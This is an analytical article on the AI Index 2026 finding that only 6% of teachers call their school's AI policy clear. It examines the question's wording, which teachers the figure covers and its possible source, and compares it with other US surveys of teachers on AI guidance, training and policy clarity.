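# The finding that only 6% of teachers call their school's AI policy clear

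## What was reported, and who sets AI rules in American schools

The finding that only 6% of teachers call their school's AI policy clear comes from a survey about American schools and their rules on generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request. The technology news site The Next Web used the finding as a headline on 14 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear*, wrote that four in five American high school and college students use AI for schoolwork, while only half of middle and high schools have any AI policy. Constantin reported that 6% of teachers in schools with a policy describe it as clear. An AI policy is a written rule on when and how students or staff may use AI. Either a school or its district, the local authority that runs a group of public schools, can adopt one.

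Forty-seven percent of students said they had wanted to use AI for a task without being sure the rules allowed it, a figure Constantin thought made the problem more concrete. On this reading, roughly half of students are guessing at the rules, and the institutions are at fault rather than the children.

### The AI Index and its education chapter

All of these figures come from the AI Index, a yearly compilation of data on AI from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to its home page, Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, the project's task is to "track, collate, distill, and visualize data relating to artificial intelligence". Much of the data comes from other organisations, and the ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), thanks LinkedIn, GitHub, McKinsey and several others for supplying it.

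Stanford HAI's *Education* (2026) follows the same method. It was produced with groups that promote computer science teaching, and draws on government statistics, the nonprofit Code.org and published surveys. The 6% also comes from an outside survey of teachers, which the chapter's text does not name. The "half of schools" figure combines the 28% that permit AI in some circumstances with the 22% that do not, so it counts a ban as a policy.

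Stanford HAI calls much of the chapter's data "limited in scope, lagging in time, or both" and considers a complete assessment impossible. There is little standardised information on AI courses in K-12 education (kindergarten through high school), so the chapter often uses computer science figures instead. Its college completion figures stop at the 2023–24 academic year.

*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford's own summary of the report, gave the same figures on student use, school policies and the 6% of teachers who call those policies clear on 13 April, five months before The Next Web's article. Constantin reported no new survey. The surveys of school students that Stanford HAI cites date from 2025 and may already be out of date, because use can rise by more than ten percentage points in a year.

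### How many students use AI

"Four in five" is at the top of a wide range. Stanford HAI puts the share of middle and high school students who use AI for school-related tasks at about 50% to 84%. In a footnote, it attributes the 50% to the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit. The research organisation RAND reported 54%, and the College Board, the nonprofit behind the SAT admissions test, reported 84%.

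For university students, the chapter relies on a survey in 15 countries by Chegg, a company that sells study help. Overall, 80% of students said they had used generative AI for their studies. The American rate was 67%, tied with Britain's for the lowest. Averaging the College Board's rate for high school students with Chegg's rate for American college students gives about 76%. Using CDT's high school rate instead gives under 60%. Stanford HAI rounds the claim up to "over 80%" in the list of takeaways at the front of the full report.

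Surveys of the same country in the same year disagree by 34 points partly because they count different things. *Hand in Hand*, the CDT study (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 (roughly ages 14 to 18) online between June and August 2025, using quotas and weights to match the national population. It found that 86% had used AI for some purpose and 73% for personal purposes, but only 50% for school. More than a third of the students had therefore used AI but not for school. These figures are easy to confuse. Mote, a witness before the US Senate's education committee, cited CDT for the claim that about 86% of students use generative AI in their schoolwork, but 86% is the study's figure for AI use for any purpose.

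The College Board counted users differently. *U.S. High School Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Adair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) asked about 600 high school students how often they used generative AI tools for schoolwork, and counted everyone who answered "often", "sometimes" or "rarely" as a user. The share of users rose from 79% in January 2025 to 84% in May. The paper does not weight the answers, though it describes its samples as broadly representative. Only 52% to 61% of students, depending on the month, answered "often" or "sometimes", so between 23 and 32 points of the 84 come from students who answered "rarely". The College Board used the narrower count when it announced a follow-up study, and gave the figure as nearly 60%.

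CDT's figure also includes students who have used AI for school only rarely, so counting them does not explain the whole gap. Perhaps a question about frequency leads students to answer "rarely" when they would not otherwise think of themselves as having used AI for school, though that is a guess. Chance is a poor explanation, because sampling error would be about three points either way with random samples of these sizes.

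Age and timing explain some of the spread. RAND's 54% covers middle schools as well as high schools, and younger students use AI less. *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (eSchool News, 2026) describes that figure as part of a rise of more than 15 points in one to two years. In a later RAND study, *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), the share using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% among middle school students and from 49% to 63% among high school students between May and December 2025, according to the education news site K-12 Dive.

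The same numbers show that age and timing are not the main reason for the College Board's high figure. In May 2025, RAND found that 49% of high school students used AI for homework, while the College Board found that 84% used it for schoolwork. Homework is a narrower category, but most of the 35-point difference must come from question wording and from who answered. Adair and colleagues warn that wording, samples and timing can all produce such differences.

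A difference between surveys can easily look like a trend. The researchers compared their finding that 69% of high school students had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in May 2025 with the 26% of teenagers that the Pew Research Center had found about seven months earlier, and called the growth steep. But in their own surveys, the use of any generative AI rose by only five percentage points between January and May.

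About half of school students used AI in 2025, according to both CDT's weighted sample and RAND's national one, and by December RAND's figure for high school students had passed 60%. These are safer estimates of regular or deliberate use than four in five, though the College Board's 84% may well be right for any contact with AI.

Constantin reported that American high school students use AI to find sources (51%), to edit or revise essays (50%) and to brainstorm (50%). But the College Board asked only students who already used generative AI for schoolwork. Among all high school students, a little over 40% use it to find sources.

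### Who can make a rule

The federal government has the least to do with the daily rules. An executive order of April 2025 set up a White House task force on AI education and directed federal departments to favour AI in grants and teacher training. Two older laws affect the choice of software. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act limits what online services may collect from children under 13, and the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act protects student records. None of these measures determines whether students may use tools such as ChatGPT for their assignments.

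States set most American education policy, including the standards for what students should learn. By January 2026, 30 states had issued guidance on AI in education, according to Stanford HAI. A research project described in the chapter found that state guidance on AI was largely nonbinding, and that most states relied on existing federal privacy laws and left the rest to local authorities.

That leaves districts to write local policy, vet the tools and put the policy into practice. How well they do this depends on their funding and how many trained teachers they have. In July 2026, *The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* (Britten, 2026) described most districts as scrambling to create or update their policies.

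Below the district, a principal can set a rule for one school, and a teacher can set one for a class or a single assignment. Adair and colleagues asked 364 high school and district administrators in June 2025 how their school or district handled student use of generative AI:

| Approach to student use | Share of administrators |
|---|---|
| Does not allow it | 39% |
| Allows it, with no policy in place | 19% |
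| Leaves the policy to individual teachers | 16% |
| Encourages it in all classes | 13% |
| Leaves the policy to departments or grade levels | 12% |

In 28% of cases, the rule depends on the teacher, the department or the grade, so a student can face different rules in different classes at the same school. A teacher there answering a survey question about "the school's policy" may have only their own rule to describe, or may reasonably answer that the school has no policy.

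Schools also control access to AI through their computer networks. In a smaller College Board survey of about 100 principals in December 2024, 55% said that students and teachers could use generative AI tools on the school network without restriction, and 8% said that the school blocked all of them. The rest said their schools blocked some tools or allowed only those that the school or district sponsored. A network block does not stop students from using AI on their phones at home, or settle whether using it there for schoolwork counts as cheating. On that question, a school may have only its academic integrity rules, which define what counts as a student's own work and may not mention AI.

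### Policies, guidance and the people they cover

Guidance is looser than a policy. It is advice on using AI that need not be binding or even written down, and it can come from a state, a district, a school or a colleague. A school can have plenty of guidance without having a policy. Education Week (2025) interviewed a California middle school principal whose district was "on our way to having a full-blown policy". The district had been trying out AI tools and had not discouraged teachers from using them, and a regional education agency had begun to send out information on the benefits and risks. The principal said the lack of a clear-cut policy had caused no confusion, but only a couple of teachers at the school used AI frequently, so there was little opportunity for confusion.

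The results depend heavily on whether informal advice counts as guidance. *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) reported a national survey in which 82% of teachers said they had received no formal guidance on how to apply AI tools to their work, while 48% had received informal guidance. If both percentages refer to all teachers, at least 30% had informal guidance but nothing formal. Such a teacher could truthfully say both that the school had told them what to do about AI and that it had no clear policy.

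Rules for staff are also separate from rules for students, and districts have not always worked on both at once. In interviews for RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), district leaders said they had put more effort into getting teachers to use AI than into writing policy on student use, mainly because they thought AI could make teachers' jobs easier. Sixty percent of districts planned to have trained teachers about AI by the end of the 2023–24 school year. A teacher in one of those districts might know which tools were acceptable for planning a lesson but have no rule for an essay that a student wrote with ChatGPT's help.

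## Tracing the 6% to the survey behind it

Because teachers can have such different rules in mind, the exact wording of the survey question matters, but neither Stanford HAI nor The Next Web quotes it. Each describes the result in one sentence, and the wording changed between the body of Stanford's chapter and the September article.

### Three wordings

The fullest version of the finding appears in the body text of the education chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, where teachers report that "only 6% of their schools had clear, comprehensive policies". Taken literally, the 6% is a share of all the schools where the teachers worked, so any school without a policy falls among the other 94%.

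In the highlights at the start of the chapter, Stanford HAI gives a shorter version, writing that half of middle and high schools have AI policies "and just 6% of teachers ...". This omits the word "comprehensive", which makes the result sound worse. A teacher whose school had one short rule that everybody understood might well have said the policy was not clear and comprehensive, but would have called it clear.

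It has also become unclear which teachers the 6% is a share of. "Those policies" are the ones that half of schools have, and only teachers in those schools can judge them. Yet the 6% is still described as a share "of teachers", without saying whether that means only teachers in those schools.

In the article's second sentence, Constantin removed the ambiguity by describing the 6% as a share of teachers who work in schools with a policy. This is a natural reading of the highlights, though it is hard to get from the body text. The headline doesn't include this restriction, so someone who reads only the headline will think the 6% refers to a different group of teachers than someone who reads on.

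The shorter versions are probably better in one respect, because they give a share of teachers, which is what a survey of teachers measures. The body text turns this into a share of schools. The two can differ because, in a random sample of teachers, a high school with 120 teachers will turn up about ten times as often as a rural school with 12, and large schools may be more or less likely than small ones to have a good policy.

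Most people will have seen the shorter wording. Stanford HAI used it in the fifteen takeaways at the front of the full report, some 300 pages before the sentence that includes "comprehensive". Lynch's April summary used it too. In September, Constantin described the gap between students' use of AI and their schools' rules as wider than almost anything else in the report. That comparison depends heavily on the harshest reading of the 6%.

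### Which teachers the 6% covers

The choice of base changes the result by a factor of two. Take 1,000 teachers, and suppose that half of them work in schools with an AI policy:

| | If the base is all teachers | If the base is teachers with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers who report a clear policy | 60 | 30 |
| As a share of all 1,000 teachers | 6% | 3% |
| As a share of the 500 with a policy | 12% | 6% |

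If the 6% is a share of all teachers, 940 of every 1,000 do not report a clear policy, and 500 of those 940 have no policy at all. The 6% would then reflect missing policies at least as much as badly written ones. If it is a share of only the teachers with a policy, 470 of those 500 would not call their school's policy clear. That would be damning for the policies schools have written, and Constantin's article conveys this second reading.

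The assumption that half of teachers have a policy is also imprecise. Stanford HAI's figure for schools seems to be based on students' answers. In a survey by the polling company Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, 28% of students said their school explicitly allowed AI, and the same 28% appears in the chapter. The figure for formal policies is lower. Project Tomorrow's *Students Have Outpaced Adults in AI Adoption* (2026) cites a US Department of Education finding that 31% of districts had a formal AI policy or set of guidelines in December 2024.

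Districts vary in size, so 31% of districts may not mean 31% of teachers. But if 310 of the 1,000 teachers had a policy, the 6% could be a share of either group. If it is a share of all 1,000, the 60 teachers who called their policy clear are about 19% of those with one. If it is a share of the 310, only about 19 teachers called their policy clear, just under 2% of the thousand. So between 6% and about 19% of teachers with a policy may find it clear, leaving aside any doubt about the word "comprehensive".

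The base also affects the comparison with students. Stanford HAI introduces the teachers' result as "even lower" than that of students, 36% of whom called their school's policies extremely clear. It omits that Gallup reported the 36% only for students who said their school had a policy. If the teachers' 6% covers all teachers surveyed, then among those who said their school had a policy, about 12% of teachers and 36% of students gave the favourable answer, a threefold difference rather than the sixfold one the printed figures suggest.

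The 6% is more likely a share of all teachers. The body text describes teachers' schools in general, and it is presumably closer to the original survey than the highlights, which condense it. This is weak evidence, however, because the same paragraph omits a restriction on the students' figure, and whoever wrote it could have omitted one from the teachers' figure too.

### The search for the survey

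The original survey would settle the matter, but it has not been identified. The chapter page that gives the 6% figure links to work by RAND, CDT, Project Tomorrow, the College Board, and Gallup with the Walton Family Foundation.

In the appendix to the full report, Stanford HAI describes the methods behind the education chapter's data on computer science courses, college degrees, university departments and other countries, but doesn't mention a survey of schoolteachers. The list of works cited that follows omits the College Board's research brief, even though the chapter takes a chart from it, so the teacher survey could also be missing from the list.

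Gallup is unlikely to be the source of the 6%, because the Gallup work that Stanford HAI cites is a survey of young people. The College Board did survey teachers. In December 2024, Adair and colleagues received answers from about 1,600 teachers of Advanced Placement courses, which offer college-level material in high school, but their brief does not contain the 6%.

The 6% figure could come from either CDT or RAND, since both surveyed teachers. Education Week (2025) reported that CDT surveyed a nationally representative sample of public school teachers in grades 6 to 12 at the same time as it surveyed students. RAND's national surveys covered teachers of core subjects as well as students, according to eSchool News. Stanford HAI cites both organisations for how many students use AI. That would explain its links to them, but it could also have taken the figure on teachers from the same work.

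The 6% could also come from Project Tomorrow, an education nonprofit that runs a large yearly survey called Speak Up. The 2025 edition covered policy, among other subjects. Here again, there is another reason for the chapter to link to the source. The chapter reports that 65% of middle school students and 73% of high school students want access to AI tools for schoolwork, and both numbers appear in Project Tomorrow's *AI in K–12 Education* (2026), a summary for companies that sell to schools.

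In that summary, 69% of teachers said that clear guidelines should be a top priority for district leaders, 59% thought most district leaders did not know enough about AI to make good decisions, and only 15% said their district gave them adequate training. A finding that 6% had clear and comprehensive policies would fit with these results, but it is not in the summary, the dashboard or the press release. Project Tomorrow's *Speak Up* (2025), the page for the organization's briefing to Congress, mentions a separate infographic it published on teachers' views.

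### How much the source would matter

The three possible sources would support the 6% to different degrees. CDT and RAND both aimed for nationally representative samples, and CDT specifies the grades and type of school its sample covers. Project Tomorrow's sample is larger but harder to interpret. The 74's *Students want schools to incorporate AI in learning, but express some fears* puts the number of teachers at 7,127, and the survey as a whole covered 670 schools.

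With a random sample of 7,127 teachers, a result of 6% would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. That margin is too small here, because teachers at the same school are judging the same policy. If everyone at a school gave the same answer, the survey would in effect have 670 independent answers, one per school, and the margin would be nearly two points. The actual margin would be somewhere between the two, since colleagues can disagree about whether a policy is clear.

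How schools joined the survey is a bigger problem. Project Tomorrow calls the study nationally representative, but it offered the survey to districts as a free service. Its *Emerging Views on the Potential Value of AI within K-12 Education Infographic* invited districts to use the survey until 30 June 2025 to inform their AI plans and policies. A district that was about to write a policy had an obvious reason to take part, and its teachers would mostly have had no clear policy to report. But a district that surveys its teachers about AI may also be ahead of its neighbours. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

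Project Tomorrow and its sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results. Project Tomorrow (2025) lists the school software company PowerSchool and the classroom app ClassDojo among its sponsors. Its summary for companies describes a "policy vacuum" and advises them to include policy templates in what they sell. This gives the organisation and its sponsors a reason to lead with the bleakest numbers, though it does not make those numbers wrong.

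If the 6% comes from CDT or Project Tomorrow, teachers answered by August 2025, more than a year before The Next Web's headline. The RAND findings that Stanford HAI cites cover the 2024–25 school year. In any of these cases, the figure would describe an earlier school year's policies, and some districts that had no policy then will have adopted one since.

If the source is none of the three, even this much is guesswork. Nobody can then know how many teachers answered, who paid for the survey, whether it covered elementary schools, or whether the question was about students' use of AI or teachers' own. Nor can anyone tell whether the share has risen unless the same question is asked again.

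How the survey handled uncertain teachers could matter as much as anything on that list. Not all surveys offer "don't know" as an answer. The 74 quoted a high school student in Scottsdale, Arizona, who said that many teachers there respond to questions about AI with "I don't know what the current policy is". Such a teacher might tick "don't know", "no policy" or "not clear". If the researchers included "don't know" answers in the total, each one lowered the 6%, and readers couldn't tell from that figure how many teachers found the policy unclear and how many didn't know what it was.

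### Asking about "clear" and "comprehensive" together

If the survey did use the chapter's words, its question was double-barrelled, meaning it combined two questions in one. Teachers can agree only if they find the policy both clear and comprehensive, so the share who agree cannot be higher than the share who would call the policy clear, and will usually be lower.

A policy is often clear without being comprehensive, or the reverse. "No AI on graded essays unless your teacher allows it" is a clear rule, but it doesn't cover maths homework, lesson planning or the handling of student records. A thirty-page document might cover all of these and still leave a teacher unsure what to do about a particular essay. Adding rules to make a policy more comprehensive may make it less clear.

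Asking whether a policy is both clear and comprehensive, rather than just clear, can sharply reduce the share of teachers who agree. Suppose again that 500 of 1,000 teachers have a policy. If 40% of them, or 200 teachers, find it clear, and 30% of those 200 also find it comprehensive, then 60 teachers would agree that it is both, or 6% of the thousand. These percentages are invented, but they show that a true answer of 6% is compatible with two in five teachers who have a policy finding it clear. The 12% in the earlier table is based on the assumption that the question asked only whether the policy was clear.

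In principle the range is even wider. A result of 6% on the combined question guarantees only that at least 6% of teachers find their policy clear. All 500 could find it clear if only 6% also found it comprehensive. In practice, some people answer whichever half of a double-barrelled question catches their attention. A teacher with a clear but patchy policy might therefore say yes, which would reduce the effect but not remove it.

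A multiple-choice question could have a similar effect. Researchers might have asked teachers to pick one description of their school's policy from a list, with "clear and comprehensive" at the top and weaker options below. Teachers with a clear but incomplete policy would then pick a weaker option, and anyone who quoted only the figure for the top option would leave them out.

In the College Board's survey, for example, Adair and colleagues asked educators which of six statements best fit their approach to AI. At high schools that allow students to use AI, about 10% of Advanced Placement teachers and 16% of principals chose "I actively encourage appropriate AI use and have implemented specific guidelines". More than 10% of these teachers may have had specific guidelines, because a teacher who had them but preferred to limit AI use could choose a different statement. Roughly half of the teachers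 picked one of the two more cautious statements, about limiting AI use or exploring it.

All of this assumes that the chapter uses the survey's own wording. Stanford HAI does not put "clear, comprehensive" in quotation marks, and its staff may have been paraphrasing. If they added "comprehensive" to a question about clarity alone, the shorter versions would be closer to the original, and the low result would be harder to attribute to the question's wording.

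The question behind the 6% may have been more demanding than The Next Web's headline suggests. Educators for Excellence (2025), a teachers' organisation, reported that just under a quarter of teachers found their school's AI policy "very clear". That is about four times the share in the headline, even though "very clear" is a stricter description than "clear".

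## What other surveys of teachers find

Researchers rarely ask teachers how clear their school's AI policy is. They more often ask whether a policy exists, whether teachers have received any guidance, or whether the school allows AI. The answers can't directly confirm or refute the 6% figure. But these surveys have known samples, and most have published their questions, so they give a better idea of what policies and guidance a typical teacher has.

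### Guidance on teachers' own use of AI

*Teaching for Tomorrow* (2026), from Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, is the largest recent survey. It surveyed 2,069 public school teachers online between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Gallup recruited them from RAND's American Teacher Panel, a standing group that RAND selects at random to represent the country's public school teachers. The margin of error is ±2.5 percentage points.

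Gallup asked teachers "what type of guidance, if any" they had received about using AI tools for each of ten tasks. Teachers could choose a "formal, written policy or official guidance", informal guidance such as verbal advice or shared norms, or no guidance. Eighteen percent had formal guidance on at least one task, 48% had only informal guidance, and 34% had no guidance on any task. The last two groups add up to the 82% without formal guidance in Langreo's article.

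In *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Gallup's article on the survey, Ash and Senseman report that fewer than one in ten teachers received formal guidance for any single task. That is compatible with the 18%, because one teacher may have a written rule on grading and another a written rule on lesson planning.

Many teachers had no guidance on using AI, formal or informal. Axios' *AI's education explosion leaves teachers in the dark* reports that the share without guidance was highest, at 71%, for using AI to get feedback or coaching on one's own teaching. It was 69% for tutoring and one-to-one instruction, 58% for grading and giving feedback to students, and 47% for making worksheets and other class materials. For each task, Gallup counted only teachers to whom it applied.

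Informal guidance was most common for preparing lessons (46%), making assignments (45%) and making assessments (43%), according to K-12 Dive. The article describes these as shares of the teachers who had received some guidance, which can't be right. If only 45% of that group had informal guidance on assignments, the other 55% would have formal guidance, or nearly three in ten of all teachers. The figures fit as shares of all teachers, since 47% with no guidance and 45% with informal guidance leave 8% with formal guidance. This mistake is easy to make, and it may also have changed the meaning of the 6% figure.

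Guidance doesn't always encourage or discourage the use of AI. Among teachers with some guidance on using AI for grading, 54% said it did neither, 36% said it encouraged them, and 10% said it discouraged them. Ash and Senseman describe most guidance as neutral, but more than half of teachers with guidance on preparing lessons, making assignments or adapting materials said it encouraged them to use AI. Formal guidance was more likely than informal guidance to favour AI, by 69% to 51% for making student materials. Neutral guidance can still be clear. For example, a rule can allow teachers to use a chatbot if they never enter a student's name, without encouraging or discouraging its use.

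One of Gallup's key findings is that most teachers are unclear about how they should use AI in their work, but its evidence is the share of teachers without guidance, which doesn't measure how clear the guidance is. Gallup did ask about clarity in other parts of the job, with five answers from "extremely clear" to "not clear at all". Forty-five percent of teachers chose one of the top two answers for what counts as excellent teaching at their school, and 38% did for how far they may adapt curriculum materials (10% "extremely clear" and 28% "very clear"). Schools have had curriculum materials for much longer than they have had chatbots, yet few teachers find the rules on them extremely clear, so a low score for AI policy would be less surprising.

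All ten tasks concern teachers' own work, so the survey leaves open how many teachers have a rule for a student's essay.

### Whether the school has a formal policy

Ipsos asked K-12 teachers separately about school policies on student and teacher use of AI in its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll for the American public broadcaster NPR. It interviewed 545 teachers from its randomly recruited panel between 27 April and 5 May 2026, with a margin of error of five points. Thirty-three percent said their school had a formal policy on student use, and 23% said it had one on teacher use.

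Ipsos offered only "yes" and "no" as answers, so a teacher who didn't know had to guess or skip the question, and just 2% skipped it. Some of the 65% who said there was no policy for students probably work in schools that have one they have never seen. They may not have needed it, since 56% of all teachers in the poll said their students didn't use AI in the classroom on any day of an average week.

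The Ipsos and Gallup surveys both suggest that about one in five teachers knows of formal rules on their own use of AI. Gallup's 18% counts teachers who had received formal guidance, while Ipsos's 23% counts teachers who said their school had a formal policy. A teacher who knew of a policy but had received no guidance would count only in the Ipsos figure, and the five-point difference could also be due to chance in a sample of 545. Forty-four percent of teachers said their school provided AI software for them to use, almost twice the share who reported a policy on using it.

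Ipsos also asked teachers to describe their school's approach to AI. Thirty-nine percent said the school was encouraging teachers to use it in the classroom, and 7% said it was discouraging them. The other 52% chose the remaining option, "They have not offered guidance / I'm not sure what the guidance is". This figure is hard to use because it combines schools that have given no guidance with teachers who missed or forgot what they were told. The question also had no option for neutral guidance, which Gallup found to be common, so teachers with a clear but neutral rule had to pick an answer that didn't fit.

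Ipsos announced the results on 5 June in *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students' critical thinking* (2026), which reported that about a third of teachers said their school had "formal guidelines" for student use of AI. Ipsos had asked teachers about a formal policy, though, and a school with guidelines may not have one.

A still more recent survey, by the American College of Education, covers training but not policy. The Educator's *America's AI edge stops at the classroom door, study finds* (2026) reported on 23 September that 54% of 694 US teachers had received no training on using or managing AI at school. The article doesn't give the survey's dates or the wording of its questions. Jodi Feikema, the college's interim chief executive, concluded that many teachers had to work out acceptable use on their own.

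That may be true, but training is weak evidence for it. A principal can email a one-page rule without training anyone, and a workshop on writing prompts may never mention the rules. The article also reports that 44% of teachers who name AI as a top classroom challenge had no training, compared with 54% of all teachers, which contradicts its claim that the lack of training is sharpest among the first group. The 54% figure is close to the result of the Ipsos poll, in which 55% of teachers said their school provided no training or professional development on AI.

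### How clear teachers find the policy

Educators for Excellence asked the question closest to The Next Web's headline for its *Voices From The Classroom 2025* (2025): "How clear is your school's policy on the use of AI?" Seventeen of its teacher members developed the questionnaire, and the research firm Penta Group ran the survey online from 18 December 2024 to 3 February 2025. Penta emailed 6,199 prescreened education professionals, and 1,002 full-time public school teachers completed the survey, a response rate of 16%. The stated margin of error is 3.1 points.

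Educators for Excellence published the answers as shares of all teachers. Dividing them by the 74% who reported a policy gives the right-hand column:

| Answer | All teachers | Teachers with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Very clear | 23% | 31% |
| Somewhat clear | 25% | 34% |
| Not too clear | 15% | 20% |
| Not clear at all | 11% | 15% |
| My school does not have an AI policy | 26% | – |

This table supports three accurate but quite different headlines. Twenty-three percent of teachers call their policy very clear, 48% call it at least somewhat clear, and 65% of teachers with a policy call it at least somewhat clear. In this survey, 26% of teachers find their policy unclear and another 26% have no policy to judge. Someone who saw only Constantin's headline might instead suppose that the other 94% of teachers find their policy unclear.

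The answer list also had no "don't know" option, so the divisions between the bottom three answers are imprecise. The "very clear" figure is more reliable, since a teacher who doesn't know the policy is unlikely to call it very clear.

Educators for Excellence has since carried out a larger survey, of more than 2,000 public school teachers. *Teachers Hold Onto the Promise of Equal Opportunity Amid Disruption* (2026), published on 2 September, draws on their answers about federal policy, and the full results are due soon. If the survey repeated the question about AI policy, those results will show whether the 23% has risen.

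### From banning AI to permitting it

CDT asked teachers which option best described their school's policy on AI use in class: generally permitted, generally banned, no policy, or not sure. In the latest round, Laird and colleagues surveyed 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 between June and August 2025.

The share who said AI was generally permitted rose from 31% in the 2022–23 school year to 36% in 2023–24 and 46% in 2024–25. Bans held at about 32% for the first two years and appear to have fallen to 23% in the third. The share of teachers who were not sure fell from about 16% to 11% and then 6%, while the share who reported no policy stayed at about 21% before rising to 26%. (The 6% of teachers who were unsure in 2024–25 has no evident connection with the 6% in the AI Index.)

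On these figures, the share of teachers who could say whether their school permitted or banned AI rose from 63% in 2022–23 to 69% in 2024–25, a small gain given that ChatGPT went from a novelty to a routine tool in that time. The rules themselves changed more, shifting from banning AI towards permitting it. Fewer teachers were unsure of their school's position, but some of those who were sure may have known only that their school had no policy.

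CDT's figures are much higher than Ipsos's 33% for a formal policy on student use, even though CDT's survey is older. CDT's question doesn't require a written policy, so a teacher whose principal has told staff that AI is fine within reason can truthfully answer "generally permitted." CDT also left out elementary schools, where a rule about chatbots may seem less urgent.

A teacher can know that a school generally permits AI without knowing what to do about a particular essay. Only 15% of the teachers had received training on how to respond when they suspected a student had used AI in a way the school did not allow. This was among the three topics teachers most wanted their training to cover.

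### The Education Week surveys since 2023

The EdWeek Research Center, the survey arm of the trade newspaper Education Week, has the longest series of questions on school AI policy. It has asked about the subject at least three times, with a different question each time.

*Schools Are Taking Too Long to Craft AI Policy* (Klein, 2024) reports on a survey of 924 educators conducted in November and December 2023. In the survey, 79% said their district still had no clear policies on AI tools. 20% said their district banned students from using generative AI but let teachers use it, and 7% said it banned the tools for everyone. Since 27% reported a ban and at most 21% had a clear policy, the 79% must include some educators who knew of a ban but found it unclear or did not count it as a policy.

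*Schools' AI Policies Are Still Not Clear to Teachers and Students* (Langreo, 2025) reports a survey of 990 teachers, principals and district administrators conducted a year later, in December 2024. Sixty percent completely or somewhat disagreed that their district had made its policies on using AI products clear to them, and the same share said this about students. The wording presupposed that districts had such policies.

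In the summer of 2025, almost 40% of 559 educators said their district or school had established "meaningful guardrails" for AI, while 45% said they "don't have an AI policy" (Rich and Lloyd, 2025, *Educators' Political Preferences Don't Always Reveal Their K-12 Positions (in Charts)*). The remaining 15% or so may include people whose district has a policy that they don't consider a meaningful guardrail.

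The 79%, 60% and 45% figures measure different things, so their decline doesn't establish steady progress. The first counts educators without a clear policy, the second counts those who disagreed that the policy was clear to them, and the third counts those with no policy at all. The favourable answers are a fairer comparison, and they rose from at most 21% to about 40%, then stayed at almost 40%. Clarity probably improved during 2024, when many districts were writing their first rules, though the change of wording could account for some of the rise. There is no sign of further improvement by the summer of 2025.

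The summer 2025 figures appear to be the latest in the series on policy itself, since later rounds covered other parts of the subject. In December 2025 and January 2026, nearly eight in ten of 499 educators told Education Week that high school students in their district were having lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. The February and March 2026 round covered teacher training. *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026) reports that 42% of teachers had received no training on using generative AI in the classroom, down from 50% in the autumn of 2025 and almost 60% in October 2024.

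The rounds on policy combine teachers with principals and district leaders, who help to write the rules and are likely to find them clearer. Leaders probably account for only part of the 40% who found the policies clear. The early 2026 sample contained 651 teachers and 225 school and district leaders, so about a quarter were leaders. If the December 2024 sample had the same mix, and every leader in it found the policies clear, about 19% of the teachers must have found them clear too for the total to reach 40%. The true share of teachers was presumably higher, since some leaders must have found the policies unclear.

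### The results side by side

The table lists the AI Index figure first and then the other surveys, from the newest to the oldest.

| Source | Who answered, and when | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index 2026 | Teachers; number and date unknown | Unknown; the chapter refers to "clear, comprehensive policies" | 6% |
| The Educator | 694 teachers; reported September 2026 | Training on using or managing AI | 54% had none |
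| Ipsos | 545 K-12 teachers; April–May 2026 | Whether the school has a formal AI policy | 33% for student use; 23% for teacher use |
| Gallup | 2,069 public school teachers; February–March 2026 | Type of guidance received on using AI for ten tasks | 18% formal on at least one; 48% informal only; 34% none |
| Laird and colleagues | 806 teachers of grades 6–12; June–August 2025 | Which option best describes the school's policy on AI in class | 46% generally permitted |
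| Rich and Lloyd | 559 educators; summer 2025 | Whether the district or school has "meaningful guardrails" | Almost 40% yes; 45% had no AI policy |
| Educators for Excellence | 1,002 public school teachers; December 2024–February 2025 | How clear the school's AI policy is | 23% very clear; 25% somewhat clear; 26% had no policy |
| Langreo | 990 educators; December 2024 | Whether the district has made its AI policies clear to them | 60% disagreed |
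| Klein | 924 educators; November–December 2023 | Whether the district has clear AI policies | 79% said no |

In every survey that asked about clarity, about a fifth or more of respondents answered favourably, or at least not unfavourably. The AI Index figure of 6% is less than a third of that share.

### Why the 6% is so much lower

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out for the gap between the 6% and the 23% that Educators for Excellence found. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 6% of 1,000 teachers gave the answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. The same formula gives a margin of about 2.6 points for the 23%, so the two ranges are far apart.

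Real surveys are less precise than simple random samples because researchers weight the answers to match the population. In the Ipsos poll, weighting widened the margin of error by about 18%, which would turn 1.5 points into 1.7. Even with only 100 teachers, the margin around 6% would be roughly 4.7 points, putting the upper end at about 11%.

Differences in who answered could explain more. Educators for Excellence may have reached teachers whose schools were unusually active on AI. Only 27% of its sample had received no training on AI tools. Education Week put the share without training at almost 60% in October 2024, about two months before the Educators for Excellence survey began. The questions differed, and some teachers may count a short video as training but not as professional development. Even so, a gap of about 30 points suggests that the samples differed and that the 23% is on the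 high side.

In the Educators for Excellence survey, 36% of teachers in charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently, called their policy very clear, compared with 15% of suburban teachers. No group reported separately was below 15%, so even a sample of only suburban teachers would have given more than twice the AI Index figure. Gallup found that guidance varied little by grade level or subject. If policies follow the same pattern, the mix of elementary and high school teachers is unlikely to explain the gap either.

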